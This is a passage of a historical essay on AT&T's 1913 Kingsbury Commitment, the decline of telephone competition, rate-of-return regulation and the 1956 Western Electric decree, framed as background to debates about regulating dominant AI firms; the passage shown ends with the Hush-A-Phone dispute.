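# The 1913 Kingsbury Commitment and regulated-monopoly bargains with dominant AI firms

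## Telephone competition and the promises of December 1913

The Kingsbury Commitment is a letter of 19 December 1913 in which Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), made three promises to the US Attorney General. AT&T would sell its shares in Western Union, the country's dominant telegraph company. It would also stop buying competing telephone companies and let those companies' customers place long-distance calls over its lines. In return, the Justice Department dropped its plan to sue AT&T as a monopoly. AT&T kept its dominance, became a regulated monopoly over the following decades, and lost its local telephone companies in the breakup of 1984.

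The episode now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, where a few companies build the most capable models. Some writers cite it as a precedent when they ask whether governments should tolerate that dominance in return for public obligations and oversight. Its value as a precedent depends first on what AT&T gave up in 1913 and what it kept.

### Two telephones on one desk

Alexander Graham Bell's patents shielded AT&T and the companies it controlled (the Bell System, or Bell) from nearly all competition until the basic patents lapsed in 1893 and 1894. About 6,000 new telephone companies then started up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, a popular history. These companies, called independents because they were outside the Bell System, began in small towns, suburbs and farming country, where Bell had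 built little, and later moved into Bell's cities. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, a legal history of the industry, find that by 1902 more than half of cities with over five thousand people had competition.

Telephone competition benefited customers at the expense of Bell's shareholders. In *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai*, a speech for the centenary of the Kingsbury letter, Pai (2013) puts the number of American telephones at 270,000 in 1894 and about six million in 1907. Bell's share fell from 95 percent to about half over the same years (49 percent in 1907, or 51.2 percent according to the Census Bureau), although the number of Bell telephones grew more than tenfold. Its reported return on investment dropped from 46 percent to 8 percent.

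Customers of one telephone system could not call customers of a competing one, so a business that wanted to hear from everyone in town kept two telephones. Portland, Oregon, had about 40,000 Bell telephones in 1913 and 13,600 belonging to the independent Home company. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997), the main revisionist history of the period, describes a hotel there with Home telephones in its 400 rooms and 45 Bell telephones in the public areas. A guest who wanted to call a Bell subscriber had to go down to the lobby. The switchboards of the two systems stood in the same room, and the Home company was willing to connect them, but Bell refused and offered instead to put a second telephone in every bedroom. The state railroad commission eventually ordered the connection, at three and a half cents a call.

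That hotel illustrates two economic concepts, network effects and natural monopoly. Because of network effects, a telephone becomes more useful to its owner as more people join the network it can reach. A Portland household choosing a single telephone had good reason to pick Bell even if Home charged less, because Bell's line reached three times as many others. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more. The second telephone in the bedroom illustrates the argument from natural monopoly, because it needed a second wire back to a second exchange.

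Contemporaries took the waste from duplicate telephone systems seriously. A 1910 *Review of Reviews* article, reprinted in Judson's handbook for debaters, *Selected Articles on Government Ownership of Telegraph and Telephone* (1914), reported that in eight of the largest cities with two systems, only 12 percent of users subscribed to both, and the rest could not all reach one another. The article called the expense of duplication "the price of suspicion". Other things being equal, a combined company could serve these users more cheaply because it would not need duplicate poles, wires and operators.

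The case for a single owner was weaker than this suggests. The same magazine told investors that a telephone company, unlike most businesses, faced a rising cost per instrument as it grew. The reason was switching. A small town needed one switchboard, while Manhattan in 1905 needed seventeen central offices, each able to connect its own subscribers with those of the other sixteen. Network effects favour joined networks, but two owners can join their networks by agreement or under orders. Duplication did not necessarily leave customers worse off, either. Janson and Yoo report that someone who bought both services typically paid less than a single Bell line had cost under the patents. Mueller argues that the two sides' refusal to connect with each other even sped up construction, since each had to extend its own wires to offer more people to call.

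### Vail's single system

Trying to outbuild the independents strained Bell's finances, and in 1907 the banking interests around J. P. Morgan took control of AT&T and brought back a former president, Theodore Vail. Under Vail the company bought rivals instead. "Opposition companies have been acquired and merged into the Bell System" wherever the law and public opinion allowed, according to its annual report for 1910. Bell offered to divide the territory with independents that would not sell. It would withdraw from direct competition with them and connect them to its long-distance lines if they promised not to expand.

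That offer had force because Bell generally denied long-distance connection to companies that competed with it. The case of La Crosse, Wisconsin, suggests that this refusal helped Bell keep its customers. Bell had 1,400 subscribers there and the independent company had 4,200, but only Bell's lines covered the whole country. After the state commission ordered the two companies to link their long-distance lines, with an extra charge for customers who used the link, Bell lost local subscribers over four years until its exchange closed. Mueller takes this as proof that Bell was right to fear connecting with its competitors. The outcome was different in Janesville, in the same state, where the commission ordered the companies to connect local calls as well. Their market shares stabilized, although the two exchanges later merged.

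In 1909 AT&T also bought about 30 percent of Western Union, and Vail became president of both companies. Customers could now phone in their telegrams to the office, and cheap overnight telegrams followed.

Vail promoted the programme under the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service", which entered national advertising in 1908. Universal service then meant that every subscriber could reach every other; it only later came to mean cheap service for every household. To provide it, Bell would have to buy the rival systems or connect them to its own. Vail argued to shareholders in 1910 that rival exchanges laid duplicate wires, conduits and switchboards to chase the same customers, leaving the public to support two plants. He said a single regulated company could put the same capital into one network, earn a steady return and raise money more easily for extensions. He therefore considered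 competition and regulation "inconsistent with each other".

This argument conflates a unified network, which interconnection could supply, with unified ownership, which suited Bell. It still persuaded many regulators. California's commission looked at the improvements Bell had made under pressure from new entrants and concluded that a properly supervised monopoly should have made them already. Vail's acceptance of regulation was also a real change, since AT&T had long opposed government oversight of its rates.

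### Pressure from Washington

The Taft administration at first treated each purchase of an independent as a separate local event. It grew more suspicious in 1912, when Attorney General George Wickersham asked AT&T to delay its pending deals until after the presidential election. Vail agreed that August. A Bell memorandum from March 1913 lists 29 purchases in Nebraska, Iowa and Minnesota that the company had postponed or abandoned as a result. Bell had begun to restrain its buying well over a year before Kingsbury's letter of December 1913.

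Wickersham also passed the independents' complaints to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, which had gained authority over interstate telephone service in 1910. The commission opened an inquiry into the whole industry but later dropped it. In July 1913 the Justice Department, now under Woodrow Wilson's Attorney General James McReynolds, sued in federal court in Portland over Bell's purchases in the Pacific Northwest. Bell answered in the newspapers with statements such as *Mutual Relations and Interests of the Bell System and Public* (1913), printed that September in Oregon's Morning Enterprise. It declined to discuss the merits of the suit or the inquiry and said that its interests were best served when the public's were.

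Public ownership was the larger danger. Britain had nationalised its telephones in 1911, and Janson and Yoo describe the United States of 1913 as the only major country without a public system. At the start of December, Postmaster General Albert Burleson told Congress that every argument for government ownership of the telegraph applied equally to the telephone. Two influential congressmen were working with him on a bill to nationalise the long-distance lines.

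Mueller thinks a deal in Ohio forced the decision. Bell wanted to buy independent companies that the Morgan interests owned there, but learned from state and federal officials that they would consider the purchase a violation of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Kingsbury and McReynolds then negotiated for about two months. In *One Great Medium?*, the historian Richard John writes that the independents also took part. Their involvement may help explain why their leaders greeted the result so warmly.

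### The three promises

AT&T printed the letter in its annual report for 1913, and the text differs in places from later summaries.

Bell's first promise was to sell all its Western Union stock promptly, leaving no Bell company with any control of Western Union. Mueller counts this as a sacrifice, because running telephone and telegraph lines together saved money. Pai thinks Bell gave up little, since Western Union had never competed successfully in long-distance telephony. Both can be right, because Bell gave up a second business and the savings it hoped to make there, but no part of its telephone network. Vail told the press that the separation was no setback "to the material interests of either company". The Postal Telegraph Company, Western Union's rival, probably gained the most, as it had complained that Bell discriminated in handling telegrams sent in by telephone.

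Under the second promise, no Bell company would acquire control of any telephone company whose exchange or line "is or may be" in competition with Bell. This ban applied whether or not the Interstate Commerce Commission objected to a purchase, contrary to Broadband Breakfast's account. The promise mentioned the commission only in a proviso about deals already under way. If Bell had bought or contracted for a company but had not yet physically merged it, Bell would ask the commission or the Justice Department what to do.

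The ban interrupted hundreds of negotiations, by Mueller's account, and temporarily preserved competition in the 1,234 towns where Bell faced an independent. But Bell kept the rivals it had already absorbed, and it could still buy independents that did not compete with it. The government later loosened the ban on buying competitors.

The third promise, on interconnection, takes up most of the letter and is the most heavily qualified. An independent company that wanted its customers to be able to call Bell's customers had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange. Bell's operators would control the entire long-distance circuit. Wherever Bell had a route, its wires would carry the call the whole way, so an independent long-distance company could not share the traffic. The customer would pay Bell's regular toll plus ten cents, and could call only exchanges more than fifty miles away.

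Under the general rule, Bell would not accept a call from an independent company's subscriber to a Bell subscriber thirty miles away. The caller would need a Bell telephone as well, or would have to call someone else in that town over an independent line. If the town were sixty miles away, Bell would connect the call for a flat surcharge of 10 cents. On a call with a 40-cent toll, the independent's subscriber would pay 50 cents, while a Bell subscriber on the same street would pay 40. Because the surcharge was flat, it raised the price of the cheapest calls by the largest proportion. The letter did not provide for calls in the other direction, since Bell did not undertake to connect its own subscribers to independent exchanges.

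The letter's last two clauses exempt "long lines" calls, those carried over lines that AT&T itself operated rather than its regional companies, from the fifty-mile limit and the ten-cent surcharge. Mueller and Broadband Breakfast both describe the limit and the surcharge as applying to every call.

| Call | 30 miles | 60 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent to Bell, over a regional Bell company's lines | Not accepted | Toll plus 10 cents |
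| Independent to Bell, over AT&T's own long lines | Toll only | Toll only |
| Bell to independent | Not offered | Not offered |

The exception makes the offer somewhat more generous than its reputation suggests, though it would rarely have helped with a call to the next town. About 95 percent of telephone calls at the time went to points within fifty miles. The surcharge was also two or three times what state commissions usually set when they ordered rivals to connect.

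The independents' trade press called the connection terms "absurd" and "insane" even as it welcomed the letter as "a gift from Santa Claus Bell". Most independents expected to bargain for better terms later. The columnist J. C. Kelsey saw at once that Bell was gaining access to the independents' long-distance business and offering them no share of its own. Kelsey was right about the terms. In October 1914, the head of Buffalo's independent company asked for calls in both directions. Kingsbury refused, and a complaint to the Justice Department brought no change.

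The three promises left much of Bell's power untouched. The letter does not mention Western Electric, the Bell subsidiary that made its equipment. By then Western Electric sold telephones to independents, while Bell's operating companies bought nothing from independent manufacturers. The letter leaves Bell's local companies and long-distance network in place, sets no limit on prices, and creates no duty to extend service. It does not contain the exchange of monopoly for regulation that people now associate with AT&T, and its stated aim was close to the opposite. McReynolds replied that it would give competition a fair opportunity throughout the country, and Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, was pleased that the company had volunteered to adjust "to the conditions of competition".

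George Perkins, a former Morgan partner, wanted federal supervision of big business. In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), he argued that competition made telephone service worse and that the connection terms let Bell, rather than a public body, regulate the independents. He also objected that an attorney general had privately decided what the antitrust law required of one company, and said business could not rest on "the personal views of succeeding administrations". Perkins was not a neutral witness about a Morgan company, but his legal point holds. The letter was not a court order and had no statutory backing. If Bell broke its word, the government's obvious recourse was to bring the suit it had put aside.

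### The separate decree in Oregon

In December the government gave up a suit it had not yet filed. Kingsbury's letter did not end the Portland lawsuit, although that suit was part of the pressure on Bell. Jane Takes On History, a blog on economic history, quotes a *New York Times* report of 20 December 1913 that Washington would not proceed with a "contemplated suit" against the company as a combination in restraint of trade. AT&T's report for 1913 also treats the two matters separately. It calls the Portland case "purely local" and notes that the defence had begun to present its witnesses. Popular accounts often merge the letter with the Portland lawsuit. Pai, for instance, says that the Justice Department sued and that Kingsbury wrote the letter to settle the case.

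That case, *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, named the parent company, its Pacific and Mountain States subsidiaries, and several smaller firms. It ended on 26 March 1914 in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an order and can enforce. Bell had to dispose of its holdings in two long-distance companies, the Northwestern and the Interstate, within 90 days, and to give up the Home company of Spokane. The decree barred Bell from buying them back and allowed the government to ask the court for further orders.

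The decree was much narrower than the letter because it covered only a few companies in one region, but it was legally much firmer because Bell needed a judge's permission to depart from it. Permission was not hard to get, and when Bell's Pacific company applied that June to merge the two exchanges in Spokane, with the city council's support, it obtained the Oregon court's *Order Modifying Decree*. The Morning Oregonian (1922) reported that the court let the same company take back the Northwestern in October 1922.

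## How Bell regained its monopoly, and why historians disagree

The Justice Department also loosened the second promise in Kingsbury's letter, the ban on buying competitors, when it approved Bell's merger in Spokane in September 1914. It announced that the letter was not meant to stop a community from choosing to have one telephone system instead of two competing ones, and the Attorney General's annual report repeated the point that December. The merged company had to keep all the existing long-distance connections. Janson and Yoo attribute this policy partly to the limits of federal power. Federal antitrust law covered interstate commerce, and a merger of two exchanges whose customers mostly called each other was arguably a matter for the state.

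Many independents had finished building in the areas Bell had neglected and could now grow only by competing with Bell directly, which cost more and paid less. In 1915 the independents appointed a committee to explore joining the Bell System. The committee proposed letting Bell buy competing properties if it gave up at least as much property or territory elsewhere. The Justice Department effectively accepted this in 1917, although a federal report of 1939 dates the general understanding of the new rule to January 1918. In practice the companies measured what they traded in stations, the industry's term for telephones connected to an exchange.

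In a hypothetical example, the towns of Ashton and Brookfield each have 2,000 stations. Bell is the larger company in Ashton, and an independent is the larger one in Brookfield. Under the rule, Bell could buy the independent's 800 stations in Ashton and sell its own 800 in Brookfield.

| | Bell in Ashton | Independent in Ashton | Bell in Brookfield | Independent in Brookfield | Bell's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
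| Before the swap | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| After the swap | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Bell has half of the 4,000 stations before and after the swap, so its national share does not change either. But each town now has a monopoly. Customers no longer need two telephones to reach everyone in town, though they also can no longer switch companies if the price goes up or the service gets worse. Pai concludes that the swaps let local competitors survive but did not preserve local competition.

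### A year under the Post Office

The federal government took over the telephone companies on 1 August 1918 as a war measure and put them under Postmaster General Burleson, who had been calling for public ownership since 1913. On the way to his first meeting with Burleson, Vail told colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. Burleson had expected a selfish autocrat, but he soon considered Vail "a great, unselfish patriot" and a confidential adviser.

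The Post Office had no staff who could run a telephone system, so Bell's managers stayed in their jobs. From January 1919 a board composed entirely of industry executives directed operations. The government's contract with AT&T maintained the dividend of eight dollars a share, covered the company's taxes and protected it against losses from injuries. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government had in effect guaranteed AT&T its previous return while taking on all the risk.

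Burleson shared Vail's belief in a single system and could give orders to bring it about. Two weeks into the takeover, he told companies to proceed with the mergers they had already planned, and to plan new ones wherever the public clearly wanted them and the companies could agree on fair and lawful terms. To negotiate these deals, he appointed the president of an independent company and Kingsbury, who had promised in 1913 that Bell would stop buying competitors. Burleson approved 34 mergers of competing companies. He also announced that he would order long-distance companies to connect with any local company that had no long-distance lines, if an investigation found it practicable.

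Government control ended because almost nobody wanted it to continue. Burleson raised rates, which angered customers, and a large strike spread through parts of New England in April 1919. By June, AT&T, the independents, the state regulators and the operators' unions were all asking Congress to return the companies to private control, which it did at the end of July. AT&T kept a charge for new connections that the government had justified as a war measure. Proposals for public ownership came up again in the 1920s but attracted little support.

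### Congress lifts the ban

The Willis-Graham Act of June 1921 allowed competing telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, and exempted those mergers from the antitrust laws. The independents had asked for the bill. Representative Samuel Winslow told the House that many of them were "skating on very thin ice" and might go bankrupt if they could not sell or merge. Gabel writes in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* that the Attorney General took the new law to mean that Kingsbury's promise no longer applied.

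Bell bought 157,337 stations that year, and the independents became alarmed at what they had asked for. To calm them, Bell wrote to their trade association in June 1922. In the letter, known as the Hall Memorandum, Bell said it would buy independents only if public convenience demanded it or if there were special reasons, such as protecting its own property. Gabel thinks these exceptions let Bell buy whatever it wanted. Purchases fell to 26,341 stations in 1922, then rose to 124,611 in 1923 and peaked at 207,540 in 1927.

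The commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions that came before it between 1921 and 1934. This approval rate may overstate how permissive the commission was, because companies had little reason to apply for mergers that the seller or the state authorities opposed. Broadband Breakfast puts Bell's share of American telephones at 64 percent in 1921 and 83 percent in 1939, by which time it also had 98 percent of the long-distance wire. Janson and Yoo put Bell's share at 80 percent in 1934.

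### What the station figures show

*Monopoly Asserted*, a chapter of the online History of Computer Communications, reproduces the number of stations Bell bought and sold each year. The last column is purchases minus sales.

| Year | Bought | Sold | Net purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 135,924 | 42,645 | 93,279 |
| 1913 | 19,187 | 16,617 | 2,570 |
| 1914 | 23,327 | 1,729 | 21,598 |
| 1915 | 34,428 | 15,188 | 19,240 |
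| 1916 | 31,290 | 15,849 | 15,441 |
| 1917 | 131,853 | 10,333 | 121,520 |
| 1918 | 104,497 | 111,757 | −7,260 |

The figures come from an AT&T statement and an exhibit from a federal investigation in the 1930s. Janson and Yoo base their chart on the same table, which they cite from the Federal Communications Commission's 1937 report. The yearly figures through 1934 add up to the printed totals. For 1913 to 1917, they show 240,085 stations bought and 59,716 sold, close to Gabel's totals of over 241,000 and 58,000. The match makes a serious copying error unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that AT&T counted correctly, because Gabel relied on the same investigation.

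The definition of a purchase also changed. The figures for 1912 and 1913 cover purchases of physical property, while those from 1914 cover only "going or completed plant". The Interstate Commerce Commission's accounting rules, quoted in *New York Telephone Co. v. United States*, limited that term to whole companies and substantial units such as a central office. The small rise from 1913 to 1914 may therefore understate the real increase.

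Kingsbury's letter cannot explain the steepest fall in purchases. Bell bought 86 percent fewer stations in 1913 than in 1912, but Kingsbury did not send the letter until 19 December. Vail's agreement in August 1912 to delay purchases and the Portland lawsuit of July 1913 are more likely causes. Janson and Yoo nonetheless include 1913 in their evidence that the letter worked. They also write that purchases dropped in each year from 1913 to 1916, but purchases rose somewhat after the letter and stayed between a sixth and a quarter of the 1912 level.

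The figures are consistent with a more modest claim, that the letter helped keep purchases low for three years. They cannot prove it, because they do not separate competing companies from those that Bell could still buy freely, or show how much Bell would have bought without the letter. The threat of nationalisation gave Bell another reason for restraint, and 1912 may have been an unusually busy year for purchases.

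In 1917 Bell bought nearly thirteen stations for every one it sold, so the jump that year does not look like the result of swaps. Purchases and sales came close to balancing only in 1918, which fits the later date for the rule. Most of the 1917 purchases probably depended on the 1914 exception or involved companies that did not compete with Bell.

Purchases also account for only part of Bell's rising national share. From 1913 to 1920, Bell gained about 193,000 stations through trades, roughly 2 percent of the country's telephones in 1912. From 1921 to 1934, it gained about 968,000 more this way, or 7 percent of the 1921 total, while its share rose by 16 percentage points. Much of the rise must have come from faster growth in Bell's own network, including in towns where it had bought out its competitors.

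### Did competition die, or did someone kill it?

In *The Love of Monopoly*, a 2011 review of Richard John's *Network Nation*, Wu asks whether telephone competition "died" or "was murdered". Those who think it died a natural death usually say the telephone was a natural monopoly. Janson and Yoo disagree, citing government data from 1916 that show larger companies had higher operating costs per telephone. Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that the cost of switching in large cities was still a problem: "The profit per unit decreases as the number of units increases." Bell did not begin installing mechanical switches until the 1920s.

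These data do not rule out a natural monopoly. Large companies tended to serve large cities, where connecting everyone was harder however many companies there were. The relevant comparison is between one company and two in the same city. Two separate exchanges may be cheaper to run than one partly because customers of one cannot call customers of the other, which makes the service worse.

Janson and Yoo's argument about network effects is stronger. Nearly all calls were local, and independents had more customers than Bell in much of the Midwest, so network effects there should have helped the independents. A local natural monopoly could explain why most towns ended up with one telephone company, but it does not explain why that company was usually Bell.

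Bell's access to money partly explains how it regained its monopoly. In 1899 the financier Peter Widener backed a plan for an independent long-distance network. Gabel writes that Widener withdrew at Morgan's request and the plan collapsed. Morgan's allies took over AT&T in 1907. In Gabel's view, the independents also weakened their own position by fighting one another and opposing laws that would have required Bell to connect with them, at a time when connection might have produced a more evenly balanced industry.

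Wu's book *The Master Switch* (2010) puts more of the blame on antitrust officials. In Janson and Yoo's summary of this criticism, the government broke up Standard Oil but condoned Bell's monopoly by letting it keep the competitors it had bought. The census figures in Gabel's article imply that Bell's share had already risen from 51 percent in 1907 to 59 percent in 1912.

Janson and Yoo reply that the independents still had 45 percent of the market in 1913, and that an industry frozen in that state would not inevitably have become a monopoly. They add that Bell's share was too low for a court to call it a monopoly. But the decision they cite dates from 1945, and a national share is a poor measure of Bell's power in a city like Portland. Wu's criticism is fair about the purchases before 1913, but less persuasive about the next three years, when Bell bought relatively little.

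### Protection, capture and the Postmaster General

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who later wrote about AI, rejected the natural-monopoly account in a 1994 article, *Unnatural Monopoly*, and blamed government protection for Bell's monopoly. Pai draws on Thierer and calls the Kingsbury letter a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Pai argues that Bell understood the telephone business much better than the officials did and offered them a solution that suited Bell. Because calls had to travel over Bell's wires wherever Bell had a route, a new long-distance company would have had to duplicate Bell's whole network to compete.

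The objection about long-distance calls is sound, but capture is a poor description of 1913. McReynolds was suing Bell in Portland at the time, and the settlement forced Vail to give up the telegraph business. In the same speech, Pai says that companies settling antitrust cases do not make commitments voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bell had captured the government. The evidence for capture is better for 1918 and 1919, when Bell executives helped run the telephone system for the Post Office, and for the years after 1921, when the Interstate Commerce Commission approved almost every merger. But the independents had lobbied for the 1921 law, so Bell was not alone in wanting those mergers.

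Janson and Yoo consider Burleson a major cause of Bell's return to dominance and think historians have overlooked him. His orders show clearly what he wanted, but how much he achieved is less clear. Janson and Yoo write that acquisitions "spiked in 1918", but Bell bought fewer stations that year than in 1917, and it sold more than it bought in both 1918 and 1919. Burleson approved 34 mergers, which is few compared with the 1,234 towns where Bell had faced a competitor in 1913.

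Burleson may still have done a good deal to end local competition. Bell bought about 161,000 stations and sold about 182,000 in 1918 and 1919. Trades on that scale could have created many local monopolies without making Bell any larger. The figures do not show how many of these trades resulted from Burleson's orders and how many would have happened anyway under the swap rule.

Burleson's failure may have helped Bell more than his orders did. In Wu's account, Americans had tried competition and nationalisation and judged both to be failures, which left regulated monopoly "almost as a default condition". Wu takes much of this from John's *Network Nation*, which traces the failure of competition to particular companies and the people who ran them. The independents needed to win a major city, and Chicago was their best chance, but the company challenging Bell there was badly run and eventually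 offered not to compete. This explains why the independents never had a strong base in a big city, but it does not show that they were finished, since they still had close to half the country's telephones several years later.

### Whose history?

Some writers see the 1913 settlement as a public success. *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* (2013), by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, credits it with helping to establish interconnection as national policy, and connects that policy to the later dial-up modem and internet. The commitment did little to increase interconnection at the time. Burgess and Whitehead (2007), in emails about research on Bell's history, cite Mueller's conclusion that there is no evidence of any sizable independent phone company using its long-distance terms. State commissions had also ordered companies to connect before 1913, sometimes on better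 terms. Public Knowledge's argument is more convincing if the commitment counts as a precedent, because courts had until then been reluctant to use antitrust law to force Bell to open its long-distance lines.

John, in *How Tech Giants Make History*, also considers the letter a precedent for interconnection, and calls the settlement a humiliating defeat for Bell. Losing Western Union ended Vail's plan to combine the telephone and the telegraph. John also argues that McReynolds saved the independents from financial collapse by turning the industry into something close to a cartel, and that they then enjoyed decades of stability and growth. The point about Bell's defeat is sound, but the claim about the independents is hard to reconcile with later events. They told Congress in 1921 that they might go bankrupt, and their share of the country's telephones fell from 36 percent that year to 17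 percent in 1939. John also mistakenly calls the settlement a consent decree.

John argues that so few people remember a defeat because Bell spent decades shaping its own history. Kingsbury said in 1915 that the purpose of publicity was "the formation and control of public opinion". John considers even the name "Kingsbury Commitment" a publicity coup, because it made a concession to the Justice Department sound voluntary. In 1939 N. R. Danielian, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission, found that Bell had subsidised almost every book then in print about the company. One of them was Arthur Pound's *The Telephone Idea* (1926), which the publisher Macmillan had dropped after deciding it was propaganda. These books credited Bell's success to its technology and foresight and gave little attention to politics.

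John argues that this influence extends even to Bell's critics, including Wu, who makes Vail the central figure of his book and says little about the Justice Department's part in the settlement. John's evidence about the subsidised books is strong, but his case against Wu is weaker because he shows that Wu's account resembles Bell's but does not show that Wu relied on it. Bell's publicists would also have had little reason to promote Wu and Pai's story, in which the company outwitted the government and gave up almost nothing.

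## The regulated monopoly and its breakup, 1934–1984

By 1934 Bell had about four-fifths of the country's telephones, and Kingsbury's promises no longer restrained it. The *Communications Act of 1934* set the federal terms on which it would operate for the next half-century. The act created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make wire and radio service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States" at reasonable charges. According to an encyclopedia entry at Middle Tennessee State University, Congress largely carried over its railroad-era rules for common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone at a reasonable price.

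The Communications Act of 1934 required a telephone company to serve anyone who reasonably asked. Under Section 214, reproduced on GovInfo, a carrier also needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before it extended its lines or discontinued a service. Interstate charges had to be "just and reasonable", and a carrier could not discriminate unjustly between customers, according to the rules quoted in a court opinion on vLex.

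No single document contained the whole bargain, and the protected territory came mostly from the states. Section 2(b) of the *Communications Act of 1934, as Amended* gave the FCC no authority over charges and services within a state, and most calls were local. Janson and Yoo trace this division partly to the states' anger at Burleson's wartime rate increases. The result, according to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, was that each local company had a monopoly in its franchised area and the state regulated its rate of return.

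### How regulators set the price

Commissions worked backwards from a company's costs. They let it collect enough revenue to cover its operating costs and earn a permitted return on the capital it had invested:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × invested capital)

A hypothetical company spends $60 million a year on operations, including taxes and depreciation, and has $100 million invested in wires, exchanges and buildings. If the commission permits an 8 percent return on that investment, the company may collect $68 million a year. With a million subscribers, the average bill is $68 a year.

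This protects customers from a monopoly price, but it ties profit to the amount of capital. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, worked out the consequences and applied them to the telephone industry. Suppose investors would have accepted a 6 percent return, and the company is considering spending $10 million on equipment that would save $500,000 a year in wages. Financing it would cost $600,000 a year, so an unregulated company would turn the project down, but the regulated company gains from it.

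| Millions of dollars a year | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Invested capital (total) | 100.0 | 110.0 |
| Operating costs | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Permitted return, at 8 percent | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Allowed revenue | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| What investors require, at 6 percent | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Surplus for shareholders | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Customers pay $300,000 a year more. Shareholders receive $200,000 of that, and the remaining $100,000 is waste.

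If the permitted return equals the cost of capital, the company has no incentive to overinvest, but it also has little reason to economise, because customers reimburse whatever it spends. In practice, though, a commission could refuse to count wasteful investment, and a company could keep some of its savings until the next price review. Most of the evidence for overinvestment comes from electric utilities rather than telephone companies. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists four studies from the 1970s that found excess capital in electric utilities.

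Averch and Johnson's other conclusion, which bears more directly on Bell's later troubles, is that a regulated company may want to expand into a neighbouring regulated market even if it loses money there. The capital it uses in that market adds to the total on which it earns a return. It may drive out competitors that have no captive customers to cover their losses.

### Who paid for universal service

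Under regulation, universal service came to mean a telephone that every household could afford, rather than Vail's single connected network. Some customers paid more than their service cost so that others could pay less.

Long-distance callers subsidised local service. The wire from a house to its exchange carries both kinds of call and costs about the same however much it is used, so regulators had to decide how much of that cost each service should bear. Suppose a line costs $20 a month and long-distance calls make up a tenth of its use. Dividing the cost by use puts $2 on long-distance charges and $18 on the local bill. If regulators assign $6 to long-distance calls instead, the local bill can fall to $14. Uniform prices also made city customers subsidise rural ones, because lines cost less per household where people live close together.

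Both subsidies made the monopoly harder to give up. A new company could sell long-distance calls at cost, or serve only the city, and take away the customers whose payments kept other bills low.

Historians disagree about when this became policy. Mueller dates the idea to the late 1960s and 1970s, when AT&T faced new competitors and needed to justify its monopoly. In his account, regulators began moving local costs onto long-distance rates only in the 1950s and did so on a large scale about two decades later. Janson and Yoo date the policy to 1918 and 1919, when Burleson applied the Post Office's uniform pricing to long-distance calls. State commissions followed his example in setting local rates, and statewide averaging was standard by the 1920s.

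The two accounts partly date different things. Janson and Yoo accept Mueller's dates for the long-distance subsidy, and their own evidence concerns the subsidy from urban to rural customers. Their most explicit evidence that the intention was to help rural customers is a passage from a 1987 industry history, and Burleson could have preferred a uniform price list simply because it was easier to run. But Mueller's date is too late for the goal of making telephone service available to everyone. AT&T had already written in its report for 1910 that some connection to the telephone system "should be within the reach of all", and Congress wrote a similar aim into the 1934 act. The large subsidies, and their use as an argument against competition, came later.

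### The suit over Western Electric

By the 1950s Bell's local companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, the subsidiary that Kingsbury's letter had not affected. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. If a local company overpaid Western Electric for a switchboard, the pricing formula counted the excess as invested capital, and customers paid a return on it.

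The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) recount in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. Bell would then have had to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

It was unclear whether Western Electric overcharged. *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, a chapter of History of Computer Communications (the title should say Western Electric), reports that California's commission had found its prices 45 percent below the average of independent manufacturers. This favours Bell, but the independents sold to the small part of the market that Bell did not control, which may have raised their costs. When the Justice Department asked the FCC for advice in 1955, the staff lawyer Bernard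 Strassburg drafted a paragraph admitting that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and another suggesting that it lacked the resources to use its powers fully. The commissioners left both paragraphs out of their reply.

By then the Defense Department was lobbying to keep the Bell System intact. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had helped develop radar during the war, and AT&T managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Defense Secretary wrote that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do the company "no real injury", and AT&T sent a list in June 1954. The consent decree of January 1956 followed the general outline of that list.

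The decree let Bell keep Western Electric. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force, without royalties, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. It had to license later patents at reasonable rates. The decree also confined Bell to regulated communications, which kept it out of the computer business. Stanley Barnes, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought this restriction was enough to prevent excessive prices and the exclusion of other suppliers. A House subcommittee disagreed in 1959 and called the decree "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

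### A plastic cup and a radio cradle

Bell also forbade customers to attach to its telephones anything it had not supplied or approved. The maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy, complained to the FCC in December 1948. The commission took until December 1955 to rule for AT&T, according to the court opinion on Justia. The appeals court overturned that decision, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental", and noted that a cupped hand had the same effect as the device.

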